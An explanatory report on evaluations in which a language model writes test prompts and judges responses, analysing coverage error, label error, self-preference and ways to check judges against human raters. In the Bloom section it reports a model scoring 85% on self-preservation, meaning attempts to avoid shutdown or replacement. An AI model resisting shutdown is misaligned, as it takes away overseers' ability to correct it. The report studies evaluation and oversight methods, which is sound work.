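# When one language model writes the test prompts and labels the responses, and how to check its labels against human raters

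## The roles in an automated evaluation

Language models, such as ChatGPT and Claude, are programs that answer written prompts in ordinary language. An evaluation measures how such a model behaves. Researchers give the model a set of prompts, label each response according to whether it shows a certain behaviour, and report how often the behaviour occurred. People once did most of this work. Now a language model often writes the prompts, and a language model, frequently the same one, labels the responses. This saves a great deal of money and time. But when one model does both jobs, a gap in its knowledge can distort both the prompts and the labels, and readers can't detect the distortion from the reported figure.

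### One test item from start to finish

Suppose a health ministry wants to know how often a chatbot gives dangerous advice about medicines in Swahili. The prompt author, who can be a person or a model, writes a test prompt, such as a message from a parent who asks how much of an adult painkiller to give a feverish toddler. The target model, which is the chatbot being tested, answers it. A person or a language model then labels the answer by a written rule, such as "harmful if it recommends a medicine or a dose that is unsafe for the person described". A language model that does this labelling is called the judge, though some papers say annotator or scorer. Many judges give a score, often from 1 to 10, which the researchers turn into a label with a cut-off.

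A positive is a response that shows the behaviour being tested for, here harmful advice. If the ministry runs 1,000 prompts and the judge labels 125 of the responses positive, the reported rate of harmful advice will be 12.5%.

That figure counts the judge's labels, which may differ from the number of harmful answers. To find the difference, the ministry needs people who can tell. Suppose Swahili-speaking clinicians read all 1,000 responses, and take their verdict as the truth:

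| | Judge says harmful | Judge says not harmful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly harmful | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Truly not harmful | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of truly positive responses that the judge labels positive, here 80 out of 100, or 0.80. Specificity is the share of truly negative responses that the judge labels negative, here 855 out of 900, or 0.95. The true rate of positive responses is 10%, but the judge's labels give 12.5%.

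The judge labeled 935 responses correctly, but a judge that called every response harmless would have labeled 900 correctly. That judge would have a specificity of 1 and a sensitivity of 0, so both numbers are needed to describe a judge. Missed harmful responses and wrongly flagged harmless ones also offset each other in the reported rate of harmful responses. If the judge had wrongly flagged only 20 harmless responses, it would have reported the correct rate of 10% with 40 labels wrong.

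### The optional roles

An automated evaluation also needs a labelling rule. It may also include reference answers for the judge to compare responses with, and a step that filters out bad prompts before they reach the target. Models often do this writing and filtering too.

In Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom*, the current version of a tool that builds tests for a single behaviour, one model writes both the test scenarios and the rubric that defines each range of scores for the judge. The user can edit both before running the test. *Zero-shot Benchmarking* (Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2025) describes a method in which the prompt for generating a test question can also request a reference answer. In *Petri 2.0* (2026), from Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, one model interrogates another, and a filtering model reviews the interrogator's planned action and sends it back for rewriting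 if it looks implausible.

In tests that run over several turns, the model that writes the prompts also plays the user, and sometimes simulates the user's files and software. It therefore keeps writing the test while the target model responds.

### Which roles can coincide

When a model is both judge and target, self-preference (a judge's tendency to rate its own outputs higher than their quality warrants) can inflate the result. If the target also wrote the prompts, they will probably be about topics covered in its training, in phrasing typical of its own output, so the test may be harder for other models. Even a perfect judge cannot correct for this, because it has no responses to label for the prompts that were left out.

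From here on, this report mainly covers the case in which one model writes the prompts and labels the responses of a different model, the target. Although no model labels its own responses, this setup can still suffer from circularity, a dependence between parts of an evaluation that are meant to check each other. Suppose the model that writes and labels does not recognize the market name Swahili speakers use for some antibiotic. It will never write a prompt containing that name, so responses that recommend the drug under that name will be rare in the test. When one does appear, the model will not flag it.

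One model can also hold all three roles, which adds self-preference to the problems above. Roles can also overlap partially when different models hold them. Two models from the same developer may have learned from much of the same text, and a judge that differs from the prompt author may still apply a rubric that the prompt author wrote.

### Why one model gets both jobs

The usual reason for automating a test is cost. Pombal and colleagues put the price of their English test set at roughly $5. They compare it with $500 for ArenaHardAuto, 500 difficult questions from users of a public website, and more than $100,000 for GPQA, a set of science questions written by experts.

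Automated tests are also quick to produce. For *Bloom*, Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) took only a few days to devise and generate tests of four behaviours. Fixed tests become less useful over time, either because models improve until nearly all of them score close to the maximum and the test no longer separates them (saturation), or because the questions leak into the training data for new models. A pipeline that writes new questions on demand avoids both problems, at least for a while.

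Using a model can also extend an evaluation to more languages. The organisers of WMT, an annual translation competition, hire professional translators to write the test and grade the entries, and Pombal and colleagues attribute the competition's limited range of languages to the expense. A model can write questions in any language it can produce, but if few speakers are available to write the test, few are available to check the judge. Mistakes in an automated evaluation are therefore hardest to catch in the languages where the case for automation is strongest.

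Researchers seem to use the same model to write the prompts and label the responses because they look for the best model for each job and choose the same one twice. Cost and speed don't explain the choice, since a second model as judge would cost about as much and run about as fast. Pombal and colleagues picked Claude Sonnet 3.5 because it was among the strongest models available. Gupta and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.1 agreed best with human scores as a judge and was also the most effective at drawing out the behaviour being tested in conversation. In a low-resource language, one with little text and labelled data for training models, perhaps only one or two models write well enough to be candidates.

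### How the two halves came together

Model-written tests and model judges have separate origins. In 2022 Ethan Perez and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, published *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, for which a language model wrote more than a hundred sets of test questions. Most of the questions were yes-or-no or multiple-choice, so a simple program could score the answers without a judge. In 2023 Lianmin Zheng and colleagues reported that when GPT-4 chose the better of two free-form answers, it agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other. Model judges spread quickly because they could grade open-ended responses, which a simple program could not. An evaluation that combines a model-written test with a model judge can run without a person writing the questions or reading the responses.

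### Zero-shot benchmarking

Pombal and colleagues used one model, Claude Sonnet 3.5, both to write the test questions and to score the answers. In their method, a person writes two instructions, one for each job. The question instruction has blanks for topic, difficulty, style, length and the imagined writer's background, which allow almost ten million combinations for English chat. The model wrote 500 items for each task and scored the answers of up to 22 models on a six-point scale.

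For chat in English, Chinese, French and Korean, the human check compared the automated test's ranking of models with a gold-standard ranking from Chatbot Arena, a website where members of the public ask questions and vote on the answers. Pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs of models that both rankings put in the same order, was between 0.84 and 0.86 in the four languages, while random ordering would give 0.5. The usual method of averaging scores on standard multiple-choice tests was less accurate in all four, though by less than four percentage points in English and Chinese.

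Agreement with a human ranking is evidence that the pipeline can tell better models from worse ones, but it is only weak evidence that any single score is right. A judge that gave every model one point too many would produce the same ranking. A health ministry that wants to know how often its chatbot gives dangerous answers cannot learn that from a ranking. The check also requires a human ranking, which does not exist for most languages.

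To isolate the effect of the prompts, the researchers kept their judge but replaced the questions it had written with human ones from ArenaHardAuto, machine-translated for the other languages. Pairwise accuracy rose from 0.86 to 0.90 in English but fell slightly in French. The human questions had an advantage because they came from the same website as the votes.

### Bloom

Bloom, which Anthropic released in December 2025, estimates how often a model shows one chosen behaviour, such as encouraging a user's delusions. A researcher describes the behaviour. A model then interprets the description, invents scenarios, simulates the user and any software in each one, and scores each transcript from 1 to 10. The main result is the share of transcripts that score 7 or more. Users can assign a different model to each stage, but Gupta and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.1 for every stage in their published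 results on 16 models.

The results Anthropic published with the announcement list Opus 4.1 as one of the 16 targets, so it filled all three roles in its own evaluation. Its labels for its own transcripts were not obviously lenient. It scored 85% of these transcripts above the threshold for self-preservation (attempts to avoid shutdown or replacement), among the highest rates in the table.

To check the judge, the developers scored 40 transcripts by hand and compared their scores with those of 11 models. Opus 4.1 came closest, with a rank correlation of 0.86 (1 would mean identical rankings), followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 0.75. The developers had refined the judging instructions by fixing mistakes these two models made, and they caution that this probably raised both correlations. The 40 transcripts cover 12 behaviours, about three each, which is far too few to estimate the judge's sensitivity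 for any one behaviour. Because models had generated the transcripts, the comparison could reveal wrong labels but not scenarios the models had failed to produce.

A second check came closer to testing the whole pipeline. The developers instructed a Claude model to behave in some odd way, such as becoming steadily more peppy, and checked whether Bloom scored it higher than the same model without the instruction. It did for nine of the ten quirks. For the tenth, self-promotion, they read the transcripts and found that the ordinary model promoted itself about as much. This is a good test of whether the pipeline detects obvious behaviours, but it is easier than it looks. The model and Bloom were given the same description of the behaviour, which left little room for a mismatch between what the model did and what Bloom looked for.

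Gupta and colleagues also varied the model that wrote the scenarios. For a test of political bias, GPT-5 wrote mostly neutral questions, while Grok 4 wrote more Democratic-leaning ones than any other model they tried. The choice of model therefore changed the test's questions before judging began.

### Petri

Petri, a related tool from Anthropic, searches more broadly. Researchers decide what to test by writing short "seed instructions" that each describe a situation. An auditor model turns each seed into a conversation with the target, choosing the wording of the prompts itself. A judge then scores each conversation on many dimensions and picks out the most worrying transcripts for people to read.

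For the January 2026 release, Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1 as auditors, and had Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 each judge every transcript. GPT-5.1 therefore judged some transcripts from its own audits, and one Claude model judged transcripts from another's. Averaging the scores of judges from three developers reduces the effect of any one model's blind spots, but cannot remove blind spots that all three share. Staff read some of the transcripts, but the release does not include how often human readers agreed with the judges.

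According to Anthropic, Petri has been part of the alignment assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic has since handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that outsiders will see the results as neutral. IT Brief Australia reported the move in May 2026. In Meridian Labs' current documentation, *Inspect Petri*, the user chooses the auditor, target and judge separately. The sample command uses Claude Sonnet 4.6 as auditor, Claude Opus 4.6 as judge and an OpenAI model as target, so anyone who copies it gets an auditor and a judge that are different models from the same developer.

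Anthropic's internal audit follows the same basic design, with about 1,150 scenario descriptions, mostly handwritten. Until 2026 the company always used a version of an earlier model as the auditor, to reduce the risk that a model would grade its own outputs favourably. But according to the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the report published with the model in April 2026, Mythos Preview was far better than its predecessors at drawing out bad behaviour. Anthropic therefore ran the audit twice, once with a version of Opus 4.6 as auditor and judge and once with Mythos Preview auditing and judging itself. The detailed findings differed, but the overall comparison between models stayed the same, and Anthropic saw no sign that Mythos Preview favoured itself.

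That is fairly good evidence on whether the model rates itself too favorably. It is much weaker evidence on circularity, because in each run one model both asked the questions and judged the responses. Having Opus 4.6 judge the conversations Mythos Preview conducted, and vice versa, would have separated the two roles.

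## How the errors of prompt writing and labelling combine

An automated evaluation can report the wrong rate because the test prompts differ from the prompts people send, or because the judge mislabels the responses. When one model both writes the prompts and labels the responses, it tends to leave out the cases it would label badly, so checking its labels on that test overstates how accurately it labels.

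### Coverage error and label error

Call the rate the judge reports R. Call the true rate on the same responses T, and the true rate on the prompts one cares about W. For the health ministry, W is the rate of harmful answers to the questions that Swahili speakers actually ask. Adding and subtracting T gives:

R − W = (T − W) + (R − T)

T − W is the coverage error and R − T is the label error. The equation requires no assumptions about the model or the behaviour, so it holds for any evaluation that reports a rate.

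Survey researchers similarly divide error into representation error, when the respondents differ from the population, and measurement error, when the recorded answers differ from the truth. *TED-On* (2019) adapts this framework to data from online platforms. Here, "coverage error" means any error that comes from unrepresentative prompts, although survey researchers use the term for only one of several representation errors.

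Human raters can measure the label error by labelling the evaluation's own responses. The coverage error is harder to measure because the evaluation contains no real prompts. Measuring it requires real prompts, or at least people who know what they look like. Either error can be positive or negative, so the two can cancel and leave the reported rate correct by accident.

Coverage error can be large even when no judge is involved. Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *The Coverage Illusion*, tested how much it helps to have a language model draft a hypothetical answer and search with that draft. They used 1,000 real queries submitted to the Danish National Encyclopedia and sets of 1,000 model-written ones, and counted how often a search returned any documents. Compared with an ordinary search, the method raised the success rate by 32.9 percentage points on model-written keyword queries but only 14.2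 points on real queries.

Model-written prompts can also omit whole types of request. *Beyond Benchmark Scores* (2026) compared model-written questions with real ones on topics such as class schedules and exam deadlines. Nearly half of the real questions needed live data or a refusal. The model had written its questions from existing documents, so every one had an answer.

### A test that avoids coded language

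Suppose 60% of the real requests to a chatbot are in plain language and 40% are in local coded language, such as street names for drugs. The chatbot gives harmful answers to 10% of the plain requests and 40% of the coded ones. The true rate of harmful answers is 0.60 × 10% + 0.40 × 40% = 22%.

The model that writes the test handles the idiom poorly, so 95% of its prompts are plain and 5% are coded. The true rate on its test is 0.95 × 10% + 0.05 × 40% = 11.5%. When the same model labels the responses, it flags 90% of the harmful answers to plain prompts, 40% of those to coded prompts, and no harmless answers. The reported rate is therefore 0.90 × 9.5% + 0.40 × 2% = 9.35%. The coverage error is −10.5 points and the label error is −2.15 points, so the reported rate is 12.65 points too low.

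The label error looks small because the model wrote so few of the prompts it labels badly. Its sensitivity is 81% on its own prompts (9.35 out of 11.5), but it would be only 54% on real requests (11.8 out of 22). Sensitivity depends on the mix of prompts, so a figure from the model's own test can greatly overstate the judge's sensitivity on other prompts.

The reported rate for each combination of prompts and labels, if the human labels are correct, is:

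| | Model's labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Model's prompts | 9.35% | 11.5% |
| Real prompts | 11.8% | 22% |

Replacing only the labels raises the figure by 2.15 points, replacing only the prompts raises it by 2.45, and replacing both raises it by 12.65. Someone who tested each replacement separately could easily conclude that neither mattered much.

Having humans label the responses to the model's prompts raises the figure only to 11.5%, however many raters the ministry hires. A statistical correction based on a human-labelled subsample has the same limit, because both methods correct only the label error.

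The same reasoning works for any division of prompts into types. The coverage error is the sum, over all types, of each type's harm rate multiplied by the difference between its share of the test and its share of real requests. The label error weights the judge's mistakes on each type by that type's share of the test. If the model writes fewer prompts of a type it labels badly, the label error shrinks, but the coverage error grows more negative if the target also does worst on that type. This assumes that a coded prompt from the model is as likely to draw a harmful answer as a coded prompt from a real user. Any difference adds to the coverage error.

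### How realistic the example is

The numbers in the example are invented, but there is evidence for both halves of the mechanism. For the judging half, Carpenter, Samori and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models can disambiguate opioid slang on social media*, took 160 tweets, half of them about opioids, and replaced the slang with names of Pokémon characters to imitate slang too new for a model to have learned. On average, GPT-4, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 found 58.7% of the opioid tweets, and 98.1% of the tweets they flagged were about opioids. All four models labelled at least 90% of the tweets correctly when the original slang was left in. As in the example, unfamiliar slang caused many misses and few false alarms.

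Context doesn't always help. *Understanding Interpretation Difficulty in Harmful Online Communication* (2026) found that models often took a coded expression literally when the literal meaning was plausible, and that they also misunderstood local references. For example, a model interpreted "djs" in the message "How much djs left?" as being about discounts, when it referred to David Jones, an Australian department store.

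*How do Language Models Generate Slang* (Wu and Sun, 2025) compares slang produced by GPT-4o and Llama 3 with entries in the Online Slang Dictionary. The human slang was often about sex or used profanity, while the models' slang was more often about vaguer, more positive ideas such as energy and excitement. Wu and Sun suggest that this may be because models are trained to avoid offensive output. Inventing slang is a different task from writing test prompts, but a model with this habit would probably write too few of the requests that a test for harmful answers most needs.

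### What separate roles can reveal

If different people or models write the prompts and label the responses, the work of one can expose a gap in the other's. For example, if a native speaker writes the prompts in realistic proportions and the model only labels the responses, 40% of the prompts are coded. Raters who check a sample of the labels will soon notice that the model misses most of the harmful answers to them.

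Suppose instead that the model writes the prompts and a native speaker labels the responses. The speaker finds harmful answers to 40% of the few coded prompts and 10% of the plain ones, which strongly suggests that the test needs more coded prompts. If the model labels the same responses, the measured rates are 16% and 9%, which suggest this much less strongly.

This works only if the two parties fail on different cases. In software, *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* (2026) found that people and models often do. Pairing a human-written program with a model-written one improved reliability by a factor of 2 to 15 on three programming problems.

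Using one model for both roles does not always make the errors worse, however. Rahmani, Ramineni and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation*, analysed a test of search systems that had both human and GPT-4 queries, and both human and GPT-4 labels. With human labels, and after adjusting for features such as query length, systems scored 0.059 higher on GPT-4's queries than on human queries by one measure of search quality and 0.030 higher by another, both on scales from 0 to 1. With GPT-4's labels, the first gap shrank to 0.019 and the second grew to 0.056. GPT-4 also gave higher ratings overall than the human raters did. Each role therefore introduced an error, but combining the roles had no consistent effect on the gap. GPT-4 wrote only 18 of the 82 queries, and it probably has few blind spots in English web search, so this is weak evidence about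 dialects. *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (2025) separates the two roles in a similar way for translation.

### Other routes to a shared error

A judge that sees the prompt can often guess what its author was trying to provoke, and may label that instead of the response. Suppose a coded prompt asks for a dangerous drug, and the chatbot misunderstands and gives harmless advice about sweets. A judge that recognises the coded request may still label the answer harmful. The model that wrote the prompt is probably especially good at guessing its purpose. The opposite error can also occur, when an innocent-looking prompt leads the judge to label a harmful answer harmless.

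Some evaluations tell the judge what to expect. One of the judging instructions in *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) states whether the prompt is meant to be harmful or benign. In contrast, *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026) tells its judge to ignore the user's intent and consider only the information in the response. A subtler cue is the mix of worked examples in the judge's instructions. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) found that a judge accepted more answers when most of the examples were acceptances, but did not accept fewer when most were rejections.

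A judge may label a response by what the prompt was designed to provoke instead of what the response says. To test for this error, researchers can pair a harmless response with a prompt written to provoke harm and see whether the judge labels the response harmful. They can also compare the judge's labels with human labels. If the judge makes this error, its mistakes will be concentrated in cases where the target model did not do what the prompt was designed to provoke.

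Many pipelines discard prompts that a model considers unclear or faulty. In *Delegation Intelligence in Deep Search* (2026), for example, a model tries to answer each question from documents that contain the answer, and the pipeline rejects the question if the model fails. The rejected question may well be ambiguous, but the model may also have misunderstood a good question. *RankJudge* (2026) describes the dilemma that the hardest items are the best at separating strong judges from weak ones but are also the most likely to be ambiguous or mislabelled.

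Filtering adds to coverage error, and can do so even when people wrote the prompts. Suppose native speakers write 60 plain and 40 coded prompts, and the model discards 30 of the coded ones as unintelligible. The true rate is about 14% on the remaining 70 prompts, compared with 22% on all 100.

Human labels on the surviving items cannot show how many good items were lost. Chang, Shi and Zang (2026), in *Constructing a Regional Slang Lexicon for Electricity Demands*, collected dialect terms from messages to a Chinese power company. Their rules removed 291 of 349 candidates, and in some versions of the pipeline a DeepSeek model helped select from the rest. A second DeepSeek model and a human expert then agreed that all 46 terms that survived in any version were dialect. Nobody labelled the discarded candidates, so this agreement doesn't show how many good terms the pipeline threw away. The simplest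 check is to keep the rejected prompts and have native speakers read a sample of them.

A model's wrong idea of the behaviour can cause errors in both its prompts and its labels. Suppose the model thinks harmful medical advice only means advice to take the wrong drug or dose. It writes no prompts about symptoms that need urgent care, which is a coverage error. If the target tells someone with chest pain to wait until Monday, the model labels the answer harmless, which is a label error.

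Human raters will notice the mislabelled answers only if they work from their own understanding of harm. If they apply a rubric that the model wrote, they may repeat its mistake, and their agreement with the judge will wrongly suggest that the labels are correct. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more direct test. A valid judge should change its verdict when a small edit alters the quality being judged, and keep its verdict when an edit leaves that quality unchanged. People have to make or at least approve the edits, because a model with the wrong idea of harm would choose the wrong ones.

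If a model writes a question with an incorrect reference answer, a target model that makes the same mistake gets full marks, and one that answers correctly loses them. Some papers call this wrong-label bias. It contributes to label error, and it can happen without a written reference answer, because the judge may make the same factual mistake as the target.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Using one model's answers as the answer key overstated the accuracy of weaker models and understated that of stronger ones.

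The same problem arises in programming. Konstantinou (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, found that when a model wrote tests after producing faulty code, the tests often repeated the fault and caught far fewer errors than tests written independently. An expert can find such mistakes by checking the reference answers as well as the judge's labels.

### Why repeating the test does not help

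Rerunning the test measures random variation but doesn't correct either error, because the same author writes the new prompts and the same judge labels the new responses. In the coded-idiom example, the true rate is 22%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 7.5% to 11.2% with 1,000 prompts and narrows to between 8.8% and 9.9% with 10,000.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how much a second checker adds. Let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of false claims that two checkers wrongly accept, and F the share that both accept. The less accurate checker exposes this fraction of the other's errors:

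1 − F / min(p₁, p₂)

If two checkers have error rates of 10% and 5% and their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.5% of cases, and the less accurate checker exposes 90% of the more accurate one's errors. If it shares all of those errors, both are wrong on 5% of cases and it exposes none. A model that returns the same verdicts on a rerun repeats all its errors, so comparing the two runs exposes none of them.

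Changing the question can reveal a few more errors. Gorbett and colleagues gave models pairs of opposite claims, such as that one number is larger than another and that it is smaller. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one. But this test misses the error when a model accepts the false claim and rejects the true one, because those answers are consistent. It would also miss the errors of a judge that always takes a coded phrase literally, for the same reason.

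In practice, consistent judges can be quite poor. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) had two small models score the same responses three times. LLaMA-3-8B repeated its score exactly for 97.3% of responses and Qwen2.5-7B for 92.3%, yet LLaMA's scores matched human ratings less well than Qwen's. In larger samples of judges, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (*Reliability without Validity*, 2026) found two that gave nearly identical verdicts on every run but strongly favoured answers based on their position.

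Repeating calls to the same judge can make a result look more certain than it is. In a safety test with three judges, Messing (2026) attributed 43.8% of the variance of the average score to the choice of judge and less than 0.5% to differences between repeated calls (*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*). Adding judges shows how much they disagree, but as Messing notes, only outside evidence can establish whether any of them is right or whether the test covers the behaviour.

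### When one model can do both jobs

Using one model for both roles does the least harm when a program can check the answers, such as when the target has to solve an equation or reply in under 100 words. Letting the program do the labelling nearly eliminates the label error, but the coverage error remains because the model still chose the prompts.

The checking program also needs to come from a reliable source. *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* (2025) found that model-written checks missed bugs in human-written code much more often than in model-written code. If the same model writes the problem and the checking program, its mistakes can cause labelling errors.

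A model can also reasonably do both jobs when the aim is to find examples of bad behaviour, since people can read the flagged transcripts and confirm them. The confirmed examples remain valid even if the model missed many others, but finding no examples offers little reassurance.

Rahmani and colleagues found that model-written tests distorted comparisons between targets less than absolute rates, but errors need not affect every target equally and can reverse a ranking. Suppose a second chatbot answers harmfully to 12% of plain requests and 10% of coded ones. Its true rate is 11.2%, about half the first chatbot's 22%. Tests written and labelled by the model that avoids coded language would give rates of 10.46% for the second chatbot and 9.35% for the first, ranking the safer one as more dangerous.

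## Testing a pipeline for circularity

To test a pipeline for circularity, researchers can have different models write the prompts and label the responses, then see whether the results change. In the revised version of *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Wenda Xu and colleagues did this with three models that also took the test, and measured how much a model's own test favours it. The design needs to be somewhat different when the model being tested is unrelated to the models that write the prompts and label the responses.

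### Three models that test one another

The task was translation. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each translated the same texts, and Xu and colleagues ranked the translations under three conditions:

- A model wrote the texts, and MetricX-QE, a separate program for scoring translations, rated the results.
- People wrote the texts, which came from a collection called FLORES-200, and a model scored the translations from 1 to 6.
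- One model both wrote the texts and scored the translations.

Each condition used 200 texts per language direction. Four directions were into English (from Bemba, Aymara, Luo and Kurdish) and two were from English (into Bemba and Aymara).

For each text, the three translators receive ranks, with 1 the best. Let θ(i, o) be model i's average rank on the test that model o ran. The bias of model i is its rank on its own test minus its mean rank on its peers' tests:

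bias(i) = θ(i, i) − mean of θ(i, o) over the other models o

A negative value means that the model ranks itself better than its peers rank it. When one model did both jobs, the average ranks over the four directions into English were:

| Translator | Gemini's test | GPT-4.1's test | Claude's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.222 | 1.509 | 1.457 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.525 | 1.222 | 1.506 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.564 | 1.782 | 1.123 |

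Claude's bias is 1.123 − (1.564 + 1.782) / 2 = −0.550. Each model came first on the test it wrote, so anyone who used just one of these tests to choose a translation model would have chosen the model that wrote that test. Claude came last on the two tests it didn't write.

For Bemba to English, the biases were −0.591 for Gemini, −0.202 for GPT-4.1 and −0.617 for Claude. Across the three models and four source languages, 11 of the 12 values were negative. The exception was Gemini on Kurdish, at 0.005.

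The models showed some bias even when they only wrote the test. With MetricX-QE as the judge, the averages were −0.124 for Gemini, −0.239 for GPT-4.1 and −0.093 for Claude. When the models also judged, the averages moved further from zero, to −0.261, −0.294 and −0.550. The increase was significant for all three in permutation tests, which reshuffled the data 10,000 times to see how often chance would produce such a gap.

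Xu and colleagues conclude that the biases from test writing and judging compound. In the condition with human-written texts, however, Gemini and GPT-4.1 favoured themselves even more than when they both wrote the tests and judged. Judging added to the bias from test writing in all three models, but test writing did not reliably add to the bias from judging.

### Repetitive text as a cause

Part of the bias comes from models choosing texts they can translate. Under the original instruction, models wrote a text and its reference translation together. Translations of Gemini's Bemba texts had an average error score of 2.73 when Gemini wrote both, and 8.49 when it wrote only the text. The bias remained when models wrote only the text. For Bemba, it was −0.515 for Gemini, −0.253 for GPT-4.1 and −0.763 for Claude.

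Xu and colleagues attribute the rest mainly to repetitive writing. In Bemba and Aymara, each model's texts shared more character sequences with its own texts on other topics than with the other models' texts, and all three models used a less varied vocabulary than human writers. Some texts got stuck in a loop, which the researchers defined as at least ten repeated four-word sequences. This happened in 22.3% of Gemini's texts, 5.8% of GPT-4.1's and none of Claude's. On this account, a model translates its own peculiar text better than the other models do, and then scores the result higher because the style is familiar.

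There is little evidence for a translation advantage. Gemini kept the loop in 81% of its translations of its own looping Bemba texts, compared with 87% for GPT-4.1 and 95% for Claude. GPT-4.1 had no consistent advantage on its own looping texts, though there were few of them. Claude's results also fit the theory poorly, since it wrote the most varied texts but had the largest bias when it both wrote and judged. Its bias from writing alone was the smallest of the three, so most of its advantage probably came from its judging.

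With English source texts, the bias nearly disappeared, staying within about 0.15 of zero for every model. The models' vocabulary was also about equally varied in English, which fits the theory. But reversing the direction also changes the language of the translations, and a judge that has trouble telling good Bemba from bad may be less able to favour any model.

The researchers repeated the test with open-ended questions of the kind people ask on Chatbot Arena. Gemini's average bias was 0.025 in English and Korean and −0.301 in Bemba and Aymara. Claude's was −0.017 in the first pair and −0.125 in the second. But GPT-4.1's barely varied between English (−0.205), Korean (−0.208) and Bemba (−0.218), so the problem can also occur in high-resource languages.

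One remedy is a diversity filter, which keeps the 50 of each model's 200 texts that overlap least with the model's other texts. Compared with choosing 50 texts at random, the filter reduced the bias for some models and left it about the same for others. It is easy to apply and worth using, but it can only select from what the model wrote, so it can't supply coded language if the model never used any.

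### When peers stand in for the truth

The bias formula uses two other models as the standard instead of human rankings, and those models have biases of their own. For Bemba to English, GPT-4.1's average rank was about 1.18 on its own test, 1.21 on Gemini's and 1.54 on Claude's. Comparing against Gemini alone would give GPT-4.1 a bias of about −0.03, and comparing against Claude alone would give −0.36. The published −0.202 is roughly the average of the two, so it could mean that GPT-4.1's test favours GPT-4.1, that Claude's test is unfair to it, or both.

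In these comparisons, every model tested also writes test prompts and judges responses. A model can do well on its own test because it translates its own kind of text easily or because it prefers its own translations. Neither reason applies to the health ministry's chatbot, which did not write the prompts or label the responses. The ministry's problem is that one model's gaps affect both the prompts and the labels, and a study cannot isolate that effect if every model it tests also writes and judges.

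One further experiment comes closer, with the same three models each writing and judging a Bemba test for three weaker open models, Gemma3-27B, Mistral-Large-2411 and Qwen3-32B. The weaker models came out in the same order on all three tests, with similar average ranks. The largest difference was for Qwen3, which ranked about a quarter of a rank lower on GPT-4.1's test than on the other two. That is slightly more than the advantage GPT-4.1 gave itself in Bemba.

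This is reassuring for ranking models that differ a lot in quality, but it provides little evidence about rates, such as the share of harmful answers. The same model wrote the prompts and judged the responses in every test, so the experiment could not separate the effects of the two roles.

### Changing one role at a time

Researchers often check a pipeline by replacing the model that writes the test or the model that judges the responses. *RankJudge*, which tests how well models spot a planted flaw in a conversation, replaced the writer. GPT-5.5 wrote the original test and ranked second on it. On a version that Claude Opus 4.7 wrote, GPT-5.5 fell to seventh and Opus 4.7 rose from eleventh to third. The other 19 models kept nearly the same order, and excluding GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 raised the rank correlation between the two versions from 0.917 to 0.979. A program checked the answers against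 the planted flaws, so the shift came from who wrote the test and not from a lenient judge.

A model does not always do better on test prompts it wrote. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the original scenarios for *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a test of models that use software tools and images. When GPT-5.4 wrote them instead, it did worse on its own scenarios than on Gemini's, and the overall ranking was similar. But GPT-5.4 worked from outlines that the original pipeline had produced, so Gemini still influenced the content. *RoleConflictBench* (2025) also found a stable ranking when a different model wrote the prompts. Together, these checks suggest that the choice of prompt writer affects that model's own rank much more than the order of unrelated models.

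Replacing the judge can change which model ranks first. *ProactBench* (2026), which tests whether models offer useful help that the user did not ask for, used GPT-5.4 as its judge and ranked GPT-5.5 first. When Claude Opus 4.7 and Kimi K2.6 scored the same responses to a sample of 50 dialogues, both ranked Qwen3.5-397B first. Since these two judges come from different developers and still agreed, a plausible explanation is that GPT-5.4 favored GPT-5.5 as a closely related model.

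With only two judges, it is harder to tell which one is wrong. *Agent Seer* (2026) used a Qwen model to rescore conversations that a Gemini model had judged. The two models gave similar scores for tool use, but Qwen consistently gave lower scores for coherence. The paper concluded that neither model could be called correct without a third judge or human labels, and it reported the coherence scores as dependent on the judge.

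Keeping a single judge is worse still. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) explains that a fixed judge's errors are mixed up with the properties of the responses and the rubric, and that no statistic computed from that judge's scores can separate them.

### Crossing authors with judges

To test for circularity when the target is unrelated, a researcher needs to vary both roles at once. The smallest useful design has two models and a group of native speakers:

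1. Give two models from different developers the same written brief, and have each write the same number of prompts.
2. Have native speakers write a smaller set from the same brief, without seeing the models' prompts.
3. Put all the prompts to the same target or targets, none of them related to the two models, and save the responses.
4. Have both models label every response by a rubric that a person wrote, without telling them who wrote the prompt.
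5. Calculate the rate of positives for each combination of author and judge.

Everything else should stay the same. If one model filters all the prompts, its gaps will also affect the other model's prompts, so this test is best run on unfiltered prompts.

It also helps to decide beforehand how to treat results that differ depending on which model wrote the prompts. For *Principled Under Pressure* (2026), a study of whether models act on their own moral judgments, Claude Opus 5 wrote half the scenarios and GPT-5.5 wrote the other half. The researchers registered a rule in advance that if the result for a family of scenarios differed by author, they would count it as an anomaly, not a finding. Such a rule keeps researchers from reporting only the more interesting result.

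### A worked table

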